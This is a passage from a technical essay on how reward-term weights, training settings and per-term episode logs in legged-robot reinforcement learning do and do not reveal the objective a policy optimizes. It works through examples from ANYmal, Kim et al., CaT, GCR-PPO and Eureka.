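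### Commands, terrain and pushes

Training maximizes the average return over the situations the simulator generates, so their frequencies act as a second set of weights. The effect is largest for commands. LeggedGym-Ex by default draws forward and sideways speeds between −1 and 1 m/s, but gives a zero command 40% of the time so that the robot learns to stand. If the other commands are spread evenly over the range, a robot that never moves earns the following share of the maximum linear tracking reward:

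| Range of forward and sideways commands | No added zero commands | 40% zero commands |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 m/s | 19% | 52% |
| −0.5 to 0.5 m/s | 56% | 73% |

The list is the same in all four cases. The range can also change during training. LeggedGym-Ex has an option to widen it once the tracking reward passes a threshold, and mjlab's *Curriculum* describes a function that widens it after a set number of steps.

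The effect of a reward weight depends on the terrain. In the 2021 paper, Rudin and colleagues used the same rewards on every terrain, with a weight of −4 on the square of the body's vertical velocity. Their steepest stairs have steps 0.2 m high and 0.3 m deep. A robot climbing them at a commanded speed of 0.75 m/s rises at 0.5 m/s, so it loses 1.0 per second to the penalty, as much as it earns for perfect linear tracking. At 0.4 m/s, it would earn 0.61 for tracking and lose 0.28, for a net gain of 0.33. These two terms therefore reward climbing the stairs at about half the commanded speed, but a reviewer who pictured flat ground would see only a mild penalty on bouncing.

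The mix of terrain depended on the robots' progress too. A robot that walked off the edge of its patch of ground moved to a harder one, and a robot that covered less than half the commanded distance moved to an easier one. To compare policies by total reward, Rudin and colleagues had to switch this system off, because better policies faced harder terrain and scored lower.

Random pushes affect how much the terms about falling matter. In the same paper, pushes change the robot's velocity by up to 1 m/s in each direction every 10 seconds, while LeggedGym-Ex does so every 15 seconds by default. On flat ground without pushes, a trained robot would seldom fall, so a termination penalty would have little effect whatever its weight.

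### Whether the configuration fills the gap

Defenders of the first view can reply, largely correctly, that engineers declare all these settings too, often in the same file as the reward list. LeggedGym-Ex keeps rewards, commands, terrain and pushes in one configuration class, and the discount factor and entropy coefficient in another class in the same file. mjlab has separate managers for rewards, terminations, commands, random events and curricula.

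| What affects the objective | Where to find it | What the reward list alone reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Reward settings, with the order of steps in the code | Nothing |
| Changing weights | Curriculum settings, or a second table in a paper | One set of weights, with no date |
| Discount factor | Algorithm settings | Nothing |
| Terminations and time limits | Termination settings | At most a penalty, without its conditions |
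| Entropy, curiosity and symmetry | Algorithm settings | Usually nothing |
| Style reward | Training settings and the reference recordings | At most a name and a weight |
| Commands, terrain and pushes | Command, terrain and event settings | Nothing |

The reply doesn't help readers of papers much, since only one of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined gave a thorough specification. It is more useful to reviewers who have the whole configuration, but they still face three difficulties.

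A declared setting may have no effect. LeggedGym-Ex's default configuration assigns 60% of the terrain to stairs, but the default terrain type is a flat plane, so the simulator builds no stairs. According to a May 2026 entry in Isaac Lab's changelog, tasks commonly declare a random disturbance force and set its range to zero. A reviewer who counted these settings would overestimate how hard the training conditions were.

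The configuration can also contain the rule for changing a setting without the value that results. The file would show how quickly CLOT's penalties can grow, but not how far they grew in a particular run. Nor would it show how far command ranges widened or how hard the terrain became as the robots progressed. mjlab logs the value that each curriculum function returns, which would supply the missing result, but it also allows a custom function to return nothing.

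Some of the objective also lies outside both the list and the settings. Isaac Lab's general curriculum function runs whatever code the engineer supplies, and a style reward depends on its recordings. A reviewer would need the configuration, code, data and training logs to reconstruct the objective. This supports the second view.

### What a complete record would contain

Leaving aside the terms that act directly on the policy update, such as the entropy bonus and the symmetry loss, the quantity maximized at update k with clipping on looks roughly like this:

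J = average of Σ γᵗ × [max(0, Δt × Σ wᵢ(k) rᵢ) + termination penalty + algorithm's bonuses]

Here γ is the discount factor, t counts time steps, Δt is the step length, and wᵢ(k) is the weight on term i at that update. The average runs over the commands, terrain and pushes in use at the time. The reward list gives at most the names of the rᵢ and one value of each wᵢ. A complete record would add:

- the code and parameters for every term, with the software versions
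- each operation on the total after the sum, in order, including clipping and the replacement of invalid values
- the schedule for every weight or parameter that changes, and the values in force when the team saved the policy
- the step length, the discount factor and every condition that ends an episode, with time limits marked as such
- the coefficients of everything the algorithm adds, plus any networks or reference recordings behind them
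- how often the robots actually met each range of commands, type of terrain and size of push, not only the configured ranges

Training software already has nearly all of this in memory and could write it to a file with each saved policy. To check the record, the team could also save a few thousand time steps of simulated motion, with the reward the algorithm received at each step. Someone outside the team would then recompute those rewards from the record alone. If the numbers didn't match, the record would be incomplete or wrong.

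## Whether the weights show how terms trade off

A reviewer with the complete record can recompute every reward and still misjudge which trade-offs the robot will make. Converting units, as the earlier arithmetic on the ANYmal list did, corrects one error in reading the weights as priorities, but three problems remain. Some terms vary more than others, the effect of a given change on the reward depends on the robot's state, and the robot's body links quantities that the list treats separately.

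### How much a term varies

Training responds to differences in reward. If a policy could move in way A or way B, term i affects the choice only through

wᵢ × (rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B))

A term that returns the same number for two behaviors has no effect on which one earns more total reward, whatever its weight. For example, when ANYmal is commanded to walk straight ahead, nearly every steady gait earns close to the full 0.5 per second for matching the commanded turning rate, so that term does little to favor one gait over another.

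Suppose the gaits available to ANYmal have vertical speeds between 0.05 and 0.15 m/s and summed squared torques between 5,000 and 15,000. The vertical velocity penalty then ranges from 0.005 to 0.045 per second, a spread of 0.04, and the torque penalty ranges from 0.05 to 0.15, a spread of 0.10. The torque penalty would influence the gait more, although its weight is 200,000 times smaller. A reviewer would have to measure the real ranges, because the list doesn't include them.

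A term's formula can also widen its range. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated humanoid to run using reward weights of 2.0 on body height and 1.0 on "joint regularization", which keeps the legs straight and symmetrical. Before weighting, the height term returns at most 1, but the joint term sums four exponentials and can return 4, so it can contribute twice as much to the reward despite having half the weight.

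The range of a term's values also changes from robot to robot. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) tuned twelve reward terms for a four-legged robot called Raibo. They then reused the weights for ANYmal C, which is about twice as heavy and has differently shaped legs, rescaling only the torque weight to allow for the extra mass. ANYmal C tracked its commands poorly and held its joints far from their default positions. The term that discouraged such joint positions had worked on Raibo, but its values were too small to matter on ANYmal C.

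*Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) reports that a policy for the AlienGo robot with an energy weight of 0.5 produced too little torque to hold the robot up. The same approach had kept the smaller Go1 stable at weights up to 1.0.

### One weight, many prices

The changing slope of the tracking curve means that speed error has no fixed price. For the linear tracking term on the ANYmal list, the rate at which the reward falls as the error e grows is

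8e × exp(−4e²)

The velocity-tracking reward falls by about 0.77 per m/s of added error when the error is 0.1 m/s, by 1.7 at 0.35 m/s and by 0.15 at 1.0 m/s. The effect of added torque also varies, because the penalty squares each torque. Adding 1 N·m in each of the twelve joints raises the penalty by 0.0025 per second if every joint is at 10 N·m, and by 0.0097 if every joint is at 40 N·m.

Dividing one by the other gives the speed that the robot must gain for the extra torque to be worthwhile:

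| Current speed error | Extra 1 N·m per joint, starting from 10 N·m | Extra 1 N·m per joint, starting from 40 N·m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 0.3 cm/s | 1.3 cm/s |
| 0.35 m/s | 0.15 cm/s | 0.6 cm/s |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.7 cm/s | 6.6 cm/s |

The highest trade-off rate in the table is 45 times the lowest, even though the two weights stay the same. A reviewer can calculate any of these rates, but can't tell which ones matter without knowing which states the trained robot spends its time in.

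The falling price at large errors has a further consequence, which is that a small change in a weight can switch the best behavior abruptly. Take a robot with a command of 1 m/s whose penalties grow with the square of its speed v, so that its reward per second is

exp(−4(1 − v)²) − c v²

Here c stands for the weight on the penalties. The speed with the highest reward is:

| c | Best speed |
|---|---|
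| 0.5 | 0.88 m/s |
| 0.9 | 0.79 m/s |
| 1.35 | 0.63 m/s |
| 1.4 | 0.10 m/s |

Raising c by 80%, from 0.5 to 0.9, slows the robot by a tenth, but raising it by 4%, from 1.35 to 1.4, nearly stops it. Above that point, the robot gets more total reward by giving up almost all of the tracking reward than by moving close to the commanded speed and taking the larger penalty. A reviewer comparing two versions of a list would probably overlook a 4% edit. Real penalties don't follow such a simple curve, and PPO may stay with whichever gait it found earlier. Still, the Solo12 researchers phased in their penalties to avoid the same kind of jump.

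### Terms that the robot's body ties together

A reward list can have separate terms for quantities that the robot cannot change independently. A robot that pushes off harder to go faster also uses more torque, hits the ground harder and may slip more. Changing one weight therefore affects quantities that other weights are supposed to control.

Kim and colleagues recorded this round by round. They started from a tutorial task in which a four-legged robot earns reward for moving forward faster than 1 m/s with little torque, and tried to get a clean trot out of it by adding penalties. The trained robot initially knocked its body and shins against things, slipped, and didn't trot. Some of their rounds went like this:

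| Penalty weights | Velocity reward | Body contact | Foot slip (m/s) | Mismatch with trot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Contact 1 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Contact 100 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 2.10 | 0.50 |
| Contact 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.23 | 0.49 |
| Contact 10,000, slip 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Contact 10,000, slip 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
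| Contact 10,000, slip 1,000, gait 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Raising the contact weight from 1 to 100 more than doubled slipping, even though the contact term doesn't include slip. The heaviest slip weight cut the velocity reward by about a fifth, so the engineers had to lower it. A gait weight of 100, in a round not shown here, barely changed the gait, while 10,000 produced a trot and slightly more slipping. Tuning took nine rounds. The published figures don't include the spread across repeated runs, so some of the smaller changes may be noise. The researchers were also arguing against tuning weights, but the increase in slipping and the loss of velocity reward are harder to dismiss.

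Gait choice also depends on the reward indirectly. In *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026), a policy chooses among several gaits at four commanded speeds, and the share of time it spends in each gait changes with the criterion. It often picks bounding when the criterion leaves out pitching, the forward and backward rocking of the body. Bounding keeps contact forces low compared with the other gaits but isn't the best for velocity tracking. A reader would not easily foresee that leaving one axis of rotation out of a penalty favors bounding.

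### A weight sweep from 2023

Researchers can measure such effects with a sweep, in which they train the same robot repeatedly with one weight set to different values. Jeon and colleagues did this in 2023 for a simulated MIT Humanoid. They tuned eight baseline terms, including two tracking terms, and then fixed those weights. They added one shaping term at a time, for an upright body, body height or joint regularization, and varied its weight from 0.1 to 10 times its tuned value. They scored every policy on the baseline terms alone, so that a larger shaping weight could not raise the score by itself.

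Heavier shaping weights made the policies worse on the baseline terms. The upright-body term did the most damage, which makes sense mechanically because a running body banks in turns and rocks with each stride. At ten times its weight of 5.0, the term competes with running, though a reader who saw "orientation, weight 5.0" would take it for a harmless preference for good posture.

Jeon and colleagues also tested the same three terms in a *potential-based* form, which rewards the change in each term from one step to the next instead of its value. Varying the weights over the same hundredfold range made far less difference in this form.

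A short calculation explains much of this. Theory calls for multiplying the next step's Φ by the discount factor, but the researchers left that out because it made training unstable. With PPO's discount factor γ, the discounted sum of the changes is

Σ γᵗ(Φₜ₊₁ − Φₜ) = −Φ₀ + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Φₜ₊₁

The starting value Φ₀ doesn't depend on what the policy does. As long as the robot doesn't fall, the rest is the original term multiplied by 1 − γ, which is 0.01 here. The potential-based terms all have a tuned weight of 1.0, so they act like direct terms with a weight of 0.01. Even with a weight of 10, they would act like direct terms with a weight of 0.1, and none of the direct sweeps went below that. A reviewer who found "height" on two lists with weights of 2.0 and 1.0 would think the terms similar, when the first, a direct term, is about 200 times stronger than the second, a potential-based one.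 The robots' heights differed accordingly, averaging 0.596 m with the direct term and 0.639 m with the potential-based one, against a target of 0.60 m.

### Gaits that come from a price on energy

The trade-off between two terms can produce behavior that neither describes. The best-known example in legged robots is from 2021. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained the four-legged A1 with a reward that had no gait term at all:

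r = −20 |forward speed error| − (sideways speed)² − (turning rate)² − 0.04 × power + survival bonus

Power is summed over the twelve joints. The speed error enters as a plain absolute value, so each 1 m/s of error lowers the reward by as much as 500 watts of power does.

They trained three policies for three target speeds. The weights on error and power were the same each time, and the survival bonus was 20 times the target speed. At 0.375 m/s the robot learned to walk, moving one foot at a time. At 0.9 m/s it trotted, and at 1.5 m/s it bounced, spending about half of each stride in the air. The real robot used the same footfall patterns. A reviewer could work out more easily from this short list than from the ANYmal list how many extra watts a given gain in speed would offset. They still couldn't predict the gaits from it, because the gaits depend on which way of moving uses the least energy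 at each speed.

Several quantities that designers usually penalize, such as torque, foot slip and joint speed, also fell during training even though the reward didn't include them, so the coupling between terms helped the designer here. But the result also depended on the training set-up. When Fu and colleagues trained one policy on randomly chosen speeds, it learned only to walk and trot, and it trotted at high speeds where trotting wastes energy. They obtained all the gaits in a single policy by training it from the separate expert policies.

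*LoComposition*, a 2026 successor, measured the trade-off by training four-legged robots on rough terrain with no gait template and sweeping the final weight on mechanical power, including a weight of zero. Higher weights lowered the cost of transport, the energy used per unit of weight and distance, but the robots could not cross terrain as difficult. The paper describes the weight as selecting "a point on an efficiency–traversal tradeoff". The chosen weight, 0.008, was the highest tested that preserved high terrain performance.

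A curve of energy use against terrain difficulty is more useful to a reviewer than the weight itself, because it shows what the designers gave up and what they got for it, while the number 0.008 has no obvious meaning. The curve is specific to this robot, terrain and training schedule, though, and the AlienGo result is a reason not to assume it holds for another machine.

### When terms pull the policy in different directions

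A weighted sum also hides conflicts during learning. Each update changes the policy's network in the direction, called the gradient, that should raise the reward. Every term has its own gradient, and ordinary PPO follows their sum. If the gradients for tracking and smoothness oppose each other, they partly cancel, and the conflict can't be detected from the sum alone.

Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, measured how often this happens. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward. They gave the critic a separate output for each reward term, and these estimates could also serve as a training log. They used the estimates to calculate a gradient for each term and counted a conflict whenever two gradients were more than 90 degrees apart.

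The GCR-PPO method then removes part of the conflict. Each term is either a task term, such as velocity tracking, or a regularizer, which encourages smooth or efficient movement. When a regularizer's gradient opposes a task gradient, the method subtracts the opposing part. For example, if the task gradient is (1, 0) and the smoothness gradient is (−0.5, 1), ordinary PPO adds them to get (0.5, 1), which halves the progress on the task. GCR-PPO changes the smoothness gradient to (0, 1), so the sum is (1, 1).

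Munn and colleagues compared the two methods on 13 Isaac Lab tasks, with ten random seeds for each. The four that involve walking came out as follows:

| Task | Conflicting pairs of terms, on average | Reward with PPO | Reward with GCR-PPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 on rough ground | 0.45 | 36.84 | 36.34 | −1.4% |
| H1 on rough ground | 1.2 | 35.54 | 35.56 | +0.1% |
| G1 on rough ground | 3.23 | 46.47 | 48.10 | +3.5% |
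| Digit, walking and using its arms | 30.71 | 23.45 | 33.06 | +34.2% |

Across the 13 tasks, GCR-PPO scored higher on ten, with an average gain of 4.6%. Gains tended to be larger on tasks with more conflicts (a rank correlation of 0.74). The gains on G1 and Digit were statistically significant, as was the small loss on Go2.

Longer lists have more conflicts. If these tasks use the lists that Sabatini and colleagues print, Go2 has eight terms and 28 possible pairs, H1 has thirteen terms and 78 pairs, and G1 has eighteen terms and 153 pairs. Only about 2% of each robot's pairs were in conflict at a typical moment. The counts may understate the conflicts under PPO, because Munn and colleagues took them while training with GCR-PPO, and its conflicts declined over time on at least one task. Isaac Lab's designers had also already tuned these lists for PPO.

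Conflict did more harm in tasks without that tuning. Munn and colleagues gave a running humanoid up to four extra objectives, such as long strides or a low body, and found that PPO often settled on a single term. GCR-PPO improved the reward by about 80% on average. Giving task terms priority mattered there, but the method did as well without it on the standard Isaac Lab tasks (4.8% against 4.6%).

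The meaning of the weights depends on the algorithm. Under GCR-PPO, a smoothness penalty can't slow progress on tracking at an update where the two conflict, however large its weight, so the weight no longer sets how they trade off. GCR-PPO also requires the designer to label every term as task or regularizer. This is close to the separation Knox and colleagues want between the true reward and the hints that help training, and a reviewer would learn something from the labels that they couldn't learn from the weights.

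### Limits in physical units

Some researchers would take many of the terms off the list altogether and replace them with constraints, which are limits the policy has to respect while it maximizes a shorter reward. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, argue that limits on joint torque and speed have clear physical meanings and shouldn't come out of a search over weights. For the Solo-12 robot, their limits include:

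| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Joint torque | 3 N·m |
| Joint speed | 16 rad/s |
| Force on a foot | 50 N |
| Body tilt on flat ground | 0.1 rad (about 6 degrees) |

A reviewer can compare a 3 N·m torque limit with the motor's data sheet and check any recording against it. Neither is possible with ANYmal's torque weight of −0.00001, because the weight doesn't set a maximum torque for any joint. The penalty is about the same for one joint at 60 N·m with the others idle as for all twelve joints at 17 N·m.

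Limits also transfer better between robots. Kim and colleagues trained seven robots, from an 11 kg quadruped to the 135 kg humanoid Atlas, with three reward terms and eleven constraints. They took the torque and joint-speed limits from each robot's description file and adjusted only the reward weight on torque. In the trotting exercise, three rounds of adding constraints achieved about as much as nine rounds of adjusting weights. When they doubled the weight on torque or smoothness for the robot Raibo, the policy still met every limit, so changing a preference no longer risked breaking a safety requirement.

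Thresholds need tuning too, and both papers contain evidence of this. Kim and colleagues used training logs to set the foot-slip limit, at 0.2 m/s for the quadrupeds and 0.5 m/s for Atlas. They also had to choose how steeply the penalty rises near a limit. When the rise was too gradual, the policy kept far inside the limits and tracked its commands less well. When it was too abrupt, unwanted body motion settled at 0.45, above its limit of 0.35. One setting still worked for all seven robots, a better record than the weights had.

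A stated limit may also be looser than it sounds. Kim and colleagues' torque constraint allows an average violation of 0.025 per step, and each joint over its limit counts for one-twelfth. One joint could therefore exceed its limit 30% of the time without breaking the constraint. The trained robots stayed well below this, but a reviewer who read only "torque limit" would not know that such frequent violations were allowed.

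In CaT, short for Constraints as Terminations, the limits on torque and most other quantities work through a price. The probability of termination after a violation is:

probability = p × (size of the violation / largest recent violation), up to a maximum of p

The software scales the rewards down by the termination probability instead of ending the episode. For torque, p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. Suppose a robot expects a future return of 3 and exceeds its torque limit by 1 N·m late in training. If the largest recent excess was 10 N·m, the violation lowers the expected return by about 0.075. If it was 2 N·m, the same violation lowers it by about 0.375. The trade-off therefore depends on p and the training history instead of a weight in the reward list.

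Strict enforcement doesn't solve this problem. When Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for every constraint, the robot learned nothing and scored 0. With their chosen settings, the robot exceeded the 3 N·m torque limit about 0.5% of the time in simulation. Making velocity tracking a constraint as well raised the success rate on a real obstacle course from 79% to 91%, but it also raised the time over the torque limit from 0.5% to 1.7%. The designers still had to trade performance against torque, even though every limit on their list had a physical unit.

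Constraints seem better than weights for auditing where a real limit exists, such as the load a motor can bear, mainly because a reviewer can test the result without knowing how training enforced it. For preferences with no natural limit, such as how much energy a meter of progress is worth, a threshold is as arbitrary as a weight.

### What would settle the point

Designers could publish the measured effect of each weight. For a nine-term list like ANYmal's, they would train policies with each weight halved and doubled, using five random seeds per setting, plus five policies with the original weights, for a total of 95 training runs. Jeon and colleagues needed about 30 minutes per run on a single consumer graphics card. At that speed, all 95 runs would take about two days.

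Results such as speed error, torque, foot slip and falls per kilometer should be in physical units, with the spread across seeds. Each row would be a weight and each column a measured quantity. In Kim and colleagues' exercise, the row for the slip weight would show that raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 cut slipping from 0.09 to 0.05 m/s and the velocity reward from 0.92 to 0.78. Readers could judge that trade-off without understanding gradients.

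Halving and doubling the weights might miss an abrupt switch like the one in the toy example, so the main penalties would need a finer sweep, as in *LoComposition*. Changing two weights at once would reveal more of the coupling. Testing all 36 pairs, with each weight halved or doubled, would take another 720 runs, or about 15 days on the same card.

If changing each weight mostly affected the quantity its term names, and did so smoothly, reviewers could treat the list as a set of labeled controls, as the first view holds. If many weights had their largest effects on other quantities, or their effects reversed direction between robots, the printed weights would mainly reflect the tuning needed to get one robot to learn, and reviewers would need to examine the table of effects instead.

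## What per-term episode logs show and hide

Every training run can produce a per-term episode log with no extra runs, whereas a weight sweep takes dozens. Framework developers value these logs because they make it easy to see which terms dominate. A reviewer can learn a good deal from them about how the robots moved, but much less about which terms caused that movement.

### What the software writes down

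LeggedGym-Ex keeps a running sum of each term for each simulated robot, with the weight and step length already multiplied in. When some of the robots reset, it averages each term's sums over those robots, divides by the maximum episode length (20 seconds by default), and logs the result under the term's name.

If every robot lasts the full 20 seconds, each entry is a rate per second on the same scale as the weights. Dividing an entry by its weight gives the average value that the term function returned. Suppose the log of a trained ANYmal contains these four entries:

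| Term | Log entry | Entry divided by weight | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity tracking | 0.85 | 0.85 | 85% of the maximum tracking reward |
| Vertical velocity | −0.02 | 0.01 | A typical up-and-down speed of 0.1 m/s |
| Joint torque | −0.05 | 5,000 | A typical torque of about 20 N·m per joint |
| Undesired contacts | −0.04 | 0.04 | One body part touching something 4% of the time |

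The list alone does not give these ranges, which a reviewer can use to work out how a change in a weight would affect the reward. The tracking entry is harder to convert into a velocity error, because an entry of 0.85 could come from a robot that always misses its command by 0.2 m/s or from many robots with uneven errors.

The log also lags behind the policy. With the settings that Sabatini and colleagues used, PPO updates the policy every 0.48 seconds of simulated time. The entry for a robot that stays up for a full 20-second episode therefore combines behavior from about 42 successive policies, while the entry for a robot that falls after one second covers only the last two or three.

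### Dividing by the maximum or the actual length

Legged Gym and Isaac Lab also divide by the maximum episode length in the versions most teams have trained with. A single line of code sets this divisor, so a reviewer should check it in the version that produced a given log. mjlab describes its divisor only as "the episode duration", which could mean either the maximum or the actual length.

The difference is large when robots fall early. Take a robot that earns 0.9 per second for tracking and loses 0.1 per second to the torque penalty, and add the H1 humanoid's termination penalty, which takes 4 off the reward for a fall. If the robot falls after 2 of its 20 seconds, the log reads as follows:

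| Term | Divided by the maximum (20 s) | Divided by the actual length (2 s) | Same robot without a fall, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Torque | −0.01 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Termination | −0.2 | −2.0 | 0 |

Under the first rule, every penalty except termination shrinks when robots fall sooner. If a robot's torque penalty doubles from 0.05 to 0.10 per second while its episodes shorten from 20 seconds to 5, the logged torque entry goes from −0.05 to −0.025, and a reader would think the robot had become gentler. Under the second rule, the tracking and torque entries are the same whether or not the robot falls, so a reader who looked only at those would miss the fall.

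Under the first rule, each fall adds exactly −0.2 to the H1's termination entry before averaging, so an entry of −0.05 means a quarter of the episodes ended in a fall.

Robots with short episodes also finish more of them, which gives short episodes extra weight in the average. Suppose one robot in ten stands on terrain where it falls every 2 seconds, and the other nine walk for the full 20. In 20 seconds, the falling robot finishes ten episodes and the others finish one each. If every robot earns 0.9 per second while upright, the average entry over those 19 episodes is 0.47 under the first rule, even though nine of the ten robots never fell.

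A reader can undo this if the log includes the mean episode length:

reward per second = log entry × maximum length / mean length

Here the mean length is 10.5 seconds, and 0.47 × 20 / 10.5 equals about 0.9. A reviewer can find out which rule a log follows by checking a term that always returns 1 while the robot is up, such as a survival bonus. If its entry stays equal to its weight while robots fall early, the software divides by the actual length.

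### Different robots with the same entry

When the command is a forward or backward speed drawn evenly between −1 and 1 m/s, a robot that never moves still collects 44% of the maximum for linear tracking:

average of exp(−4c²) for c between 0 and 1 ≈ 0.44

A robot that moves on every command but always misses by 0.45 m/s has the same entry. Higher up the scale, an entry of 0.72 could come from any of these robots:

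- one that follows every forward command exactly and ignores every backward one
- one that misses every command by just under 0.29 m/s
- one that tracks perfectly and falls after 14.4 of 20 seconds, if the software divides by the maximum length

These three problems have different fixes. The first robot may need more training on backward commands, the second a narrower tracking curve, and the third better balance. Splitting the entry by commanded speed would reveal the first problem, and the mean episode length would reveal the third.

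Averaging over time hides whether a robot's actions change a little at every step or a lot at a few steps. Suppose one ANYmal policy changes each of its twelve outputs by 0.2 at every step. Another keeps its outputs constant except that once every two seconds it changes each of them by 2.0 in a single step. The squared changes, summed over the outputs, average 0.48 per step in both cases. Both policies therefore have an action-rate entry of −0.0048, although the first makes the robot buzz and the second makes it lurch in a way that could damage a gearbox.

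Averaging a reward term over robots hides how the behavior is distributed among them. A contact entry of −0.04 could mean that every robot brushes the ground with a shin 4% of the time, or that 4% of the robots drag a shin constantly.

### Logs from training include the noise

PPO adds random noise to the policy's actions during training. Engineers usually switch the noise off when they deploy the robot, but the episode logs come from training, so they include its effects.

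For the action-rate term, a reviewer can calculate how much the noise contributes. If the noise on each output is independent from step to step with standard deviation σ, the difference between two successive noise values has an average square of 2σ². Over twelve outputs:

average squared change = change in the policy's own output + 24σ²

At the ANYmal weight of −0.01, noise with σ = 1 adds a penalty of 0.24 per second, and noise with σ = 0.3 adds about 0.02. Both are larger than the 0.0048 in the last example. If the noise shrinks from 1 to 0.3 during training, the logged penalty falls by more than 0.2 per second even if the policy is no smoother. A reviewer who wants to know how smoothly the deployed robot moves needs a log from a run without noise.

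Because LeggedGym-Ex logs its terms before clipping, the entries can also add up to a negative number when the learning algorithm received zero.

### Terms with zero weight and separate metrics

An engineer might want to log torque without penalizing it. Setting its weight to zero doesn't work in LeggedGym-Ex, because the software deletes zero-weight terms before it sets up the running sums, so torque doesn't appear in the log. A very small weight would keep it there, but torque would then be part of the reward, and the logged value might be so small that it prints as 0.0000.

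The guide for LeggedGym-Ex suggests a debugging function that prints the average and spread of each reward term before weighting, but only for terms with nonzero weights. To get these values, it calls each term's function a second time, which can make the log wrong. The feet air time function resets a foot's timer when the foot lands, so a second call in the same step finds no landing to reward. If the debugging function runs just after the reward loop, it always prints zero for air time, however the robot walks. The extra call also adds 0.02 seconds to the timer of every foot in the air, which slightly raises the real reward.

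mjlab's *Metrics* describes a cleaner solution. An engineer registers a diagnostic metric in the same way as a reward term, with a name and a function, but the metric has no weight and never enters the reward. The software doesn't multiply it by the step length either, so a metric for body height reads in meters. It divides each robot's sum by the number of steps that robot took, so an early fall does not dilute the value. The results go to the same log as the reward terms, under a separate prefix.

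mjlab can also report a metric's value at the final step instead of its average, which suits yes-or-no questions such as whether the robot is still standing. An engineer could combine this option with a metric that remembers the largest value so far. The final value would then be the worst jerk of the episode, and the buzzing robot and the lurching one would have different entries.

A log includes a metric only if someone registered it before training, so a reviewer who receives the finished log can't add one. If the team registers an unweighted metric, in physical units, for every quantity on its reward list, the reviewer doesn't have to do the conversions above.

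### Evidence that the logs help someone improve a reward

The clearest test comes from automated reward design. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 write reward code for simulated robots, with each component of the reward returned separately. The software trained a policy on each reward, then gave GPT-4 a summary of how the components and the task score had changed during training, and GPT-4 revised the best reward. Each search ran for five rounds of 16 candidates.

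To see whether the summary mattered, they ran the search again and gave the model only the task score. Performance fell by 28.6% on average over nine tasks, and by much more on tasks with many inputs. One of the nine was ANYmal following velocity commands. The measure of performance was

(method's score − score from the bare task reward) / |score from the human-written reward − score from the bare task reward|

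so a value of 1 means that the method matched the human-written reward.

The 28.6% can't be attributed to per-term logs alone, because the full summary also included general measures such as episode length. It also applies to a designer who can change the reward and train again, not to a reviewer who has to judge one finished run.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested the same idea more recently and found weaker support for it. It compared thirty design choices on nine tasks with five seeds each. Four clearly helped, including summarizing the feedback, but neither of the two forms of per-component feedback was among them. The two best methods in the benchmark were developed from one that doesn't give the model component statistics, although eight of the twelve methods in the paper's comparison of feedback do.

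The two results can both be right. *Eureka* used a GPT-4 version from March 2023, while Claude Opus 5 wrote most of the rewards in the newer paper and may need less help to diagnose a poor reward. The newer paper also reports that later rounds mostly adjusted coefficients, which limits what any feedback can achieve. A design choice without a clear benefit across nine tasks could still help on some of them. The evidence that component logs help a designer is mixed, and neither study tested whether they help an auditor.

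*Eureka* also contains a good example of a log entry that would mislead one. A reward it wrote for turning an object in a robot hand includes a term called "angular_velocity_penalty", which is zero up to a speed of 0.5 rad/s and above that equals

exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5))

The penalty is close to 1 just above the threshold but falls to 0.08 at 1.0 rad/s and 0.007 at 1.5 rad/s. An entry near zero could therefore mean that the object turns slowly or that it spins fast. The code also logs the component before multiplying it by its weight of 0.2, so entries from this reward don't add up to the total the way entries from LeggedGym-Ex do.

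### Large entries that steer nothing

Ma and colleagues instructed the model to rescale any components much larger than the others. LeggedGym-Ex's guide likewise lists one term dominating the total as a fault to correct. Both rest on the assumption that the size of an entry shows its influence, which is often wrong.

The robot that Fu and colleagues trained to save energy is an extreme case. At 0.9 m/s, its survival bonus was 18 per second. If the robot used 200 watts, the power penalty would be 8 per second, and the bonus would be by far the largest entry in the log. But every gait that keeps the robot upright earns the same bonus, so the preference for trotting over walking came from the smaller power penalty.

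Small entries can mislead as well. If a penalty for undesired contacts works perfectly, the trained robot never makes such contacts and the entry is zero. The entry is also zero throughout training if the penalty is broken, for example because the contact threshold is too high to reach. A reviewer can often tell the two apart from the start of the log, when the robot was still stumbling and a working penalty should have been clearly negative.

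*Eureka*'s instructions include a similar rule that the algorithm can't optimize a component as written if its values stay nearly identical throughout training. The rule is useful, but it would also flag a term that the robot satisfied from the start, such as the turning-rate reward for a robot with no command to turn.

### Estimating each term's influence

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed a direct measure of influence. They start from the Q-function, written Q(s, a), which is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Because the reward is a weighted sum, so is the Q-function:

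Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + wₙQₙ(s, a)

Qᵢ is the return expected from term i alone. Many learning algorithms train a network to estimate Q, and MacGlashan and colleagues gave that network one output per term. A log entry averages the reward a term has already produced across all the states the robots visited, while Qᵢ estimates what the term will produce from a given state and how that depends on the next action.

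They would ideally define a term's influence as the change in the best policy when someone removes the term. That would require training again for every term, so they approximate it with the change in the next small adjustment to the action:

influence of term i = λ × |slope of Q − slope of Q without term i|

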